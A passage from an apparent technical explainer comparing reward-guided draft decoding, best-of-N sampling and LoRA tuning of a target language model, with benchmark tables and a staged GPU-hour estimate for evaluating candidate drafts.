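| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 59.9 | 59.4 |
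| Llama 3 Instruct, 1B and 8B | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 1B and 8B, open-ended requests | 24.5 | 18.9 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the reduction in computation can be large. On one math benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter system scored 88.0% with nearly 4.4 times less computation than the target alone, which scored 85.6%. In the smaller math pair, the draft solved 48% of that benchmark's problems without help from the target. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter draft averaged only 68.5% on the six benchmarks, which suggests that the large model's contribution was important.

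On open-ended requests, reward-guided decoding was much better than the draft alone (7.1%) but worse than the target. The draft wrote 65% of the tokens without intervention, and Liao and colleagues had hardly tuned the threshold. The method is therefore mainly useful for reducing the computation a good target needs when a reward model can judge each step. It helps less with an untuned target, because the replacement steps come from that same model. Sampling several replacements and keeping the best would address this but require more computation.

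A low score for the draft's step also doesn't mean the target will do better. Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, found that when the target rewrote 70% of steps, more than half of the rewrites (about 40% of all steps) brought no improvement. They trained a small model to predict whether the target's version would be better, which cut response time by up to about half at the same accuracy.

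Best-of-N doesn't need a draft model, so a team can start using it immediately. In Li and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, best-of-10 raised gold reward more than SSS did but took over five times as long. The extra time can be acceptable for a service with few requests.

Tuning the target is often practical for models of this size. Oh and colleagues tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters with LoRA, which needs much less memory than full training because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A tuned target needs no draft to steer it, and it can learn things that a small draft can't.

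### Does full evaluation cancel the savings?

Testing drafts in stages reduces the cost of choosing one. This matters because people tune a small draft to save money, and choosing one can take thousands of runs of the large model. The following estimate starts with 12 drafts and uses Li and colleagues' timings for Llama-3-8B, which are 10.7 seconds per response with SSS and 6.5 seconds for the target alone. It assumes that other strengths take equally long and leaves out the evaluator's time.

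| Stage | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | 12 drafts on existing text, of which 4 fail | 0.5 (assumed) |
| First round | 8 drafts on 100 prompts | 2.4 |
| Matching KL divergence | 3 finalists at two more strengths, on 100 prompts | 1.8 |
| Second round | 3 finalists on 250 more prompts | 2.2 |
| Final test | Winner on 350 new prompts | 1.0 |
| Baseline | Target alone on all 700 prompts | 1.3 |
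| Total | | 9.2 |

Testing all 12 drafts at three strengths on 350 prompts and then running the same final test would take about 40 hours. The staged version has a modest risk of discarding the best draft early. If one draft is 0.3 better than the other seven, which are equally good, it will miss the top three in the first round about 5% of the time, again assuming a standard deviation of 2.0 for the differences.

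SSS takes 10.7 seconds per response, compared with 58.0 for best-of-10, so it makes up for the nine hours of computing after about 700 responses. Human judgments may well cost more than the computing, since 200 comparisons at two minutes each take almost seven hours of someone's time.

If the evaluator charges for each score, a team can also avoid paying to score prompts on which both systems give the same response, since those scores cancel out of the difference. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with a sampling method that makes checkpoints produce the same response more often. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the cost of generating and scoring responses by 46% to 51% at similar precision. Drafts that steer the target in very different ways would produce fewer identical responses, so the savings could be much smaller.

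The objection is stronger when the alternative is to tune the target. A tuned Llama-3-8B would take about 6.5 seconds per response, 4.2 seconds less than SSS. Over 100,000 responses, it would save about 117 GPU-hours, far more than either evaluation plan would use. But the tuned target would need testing too, so evaluation is not extra work created by using a draft. A draft makes the most sense when the team can't train the target, or wants to switch between several sets of preferences without storing a tuned copy of the large model for each.
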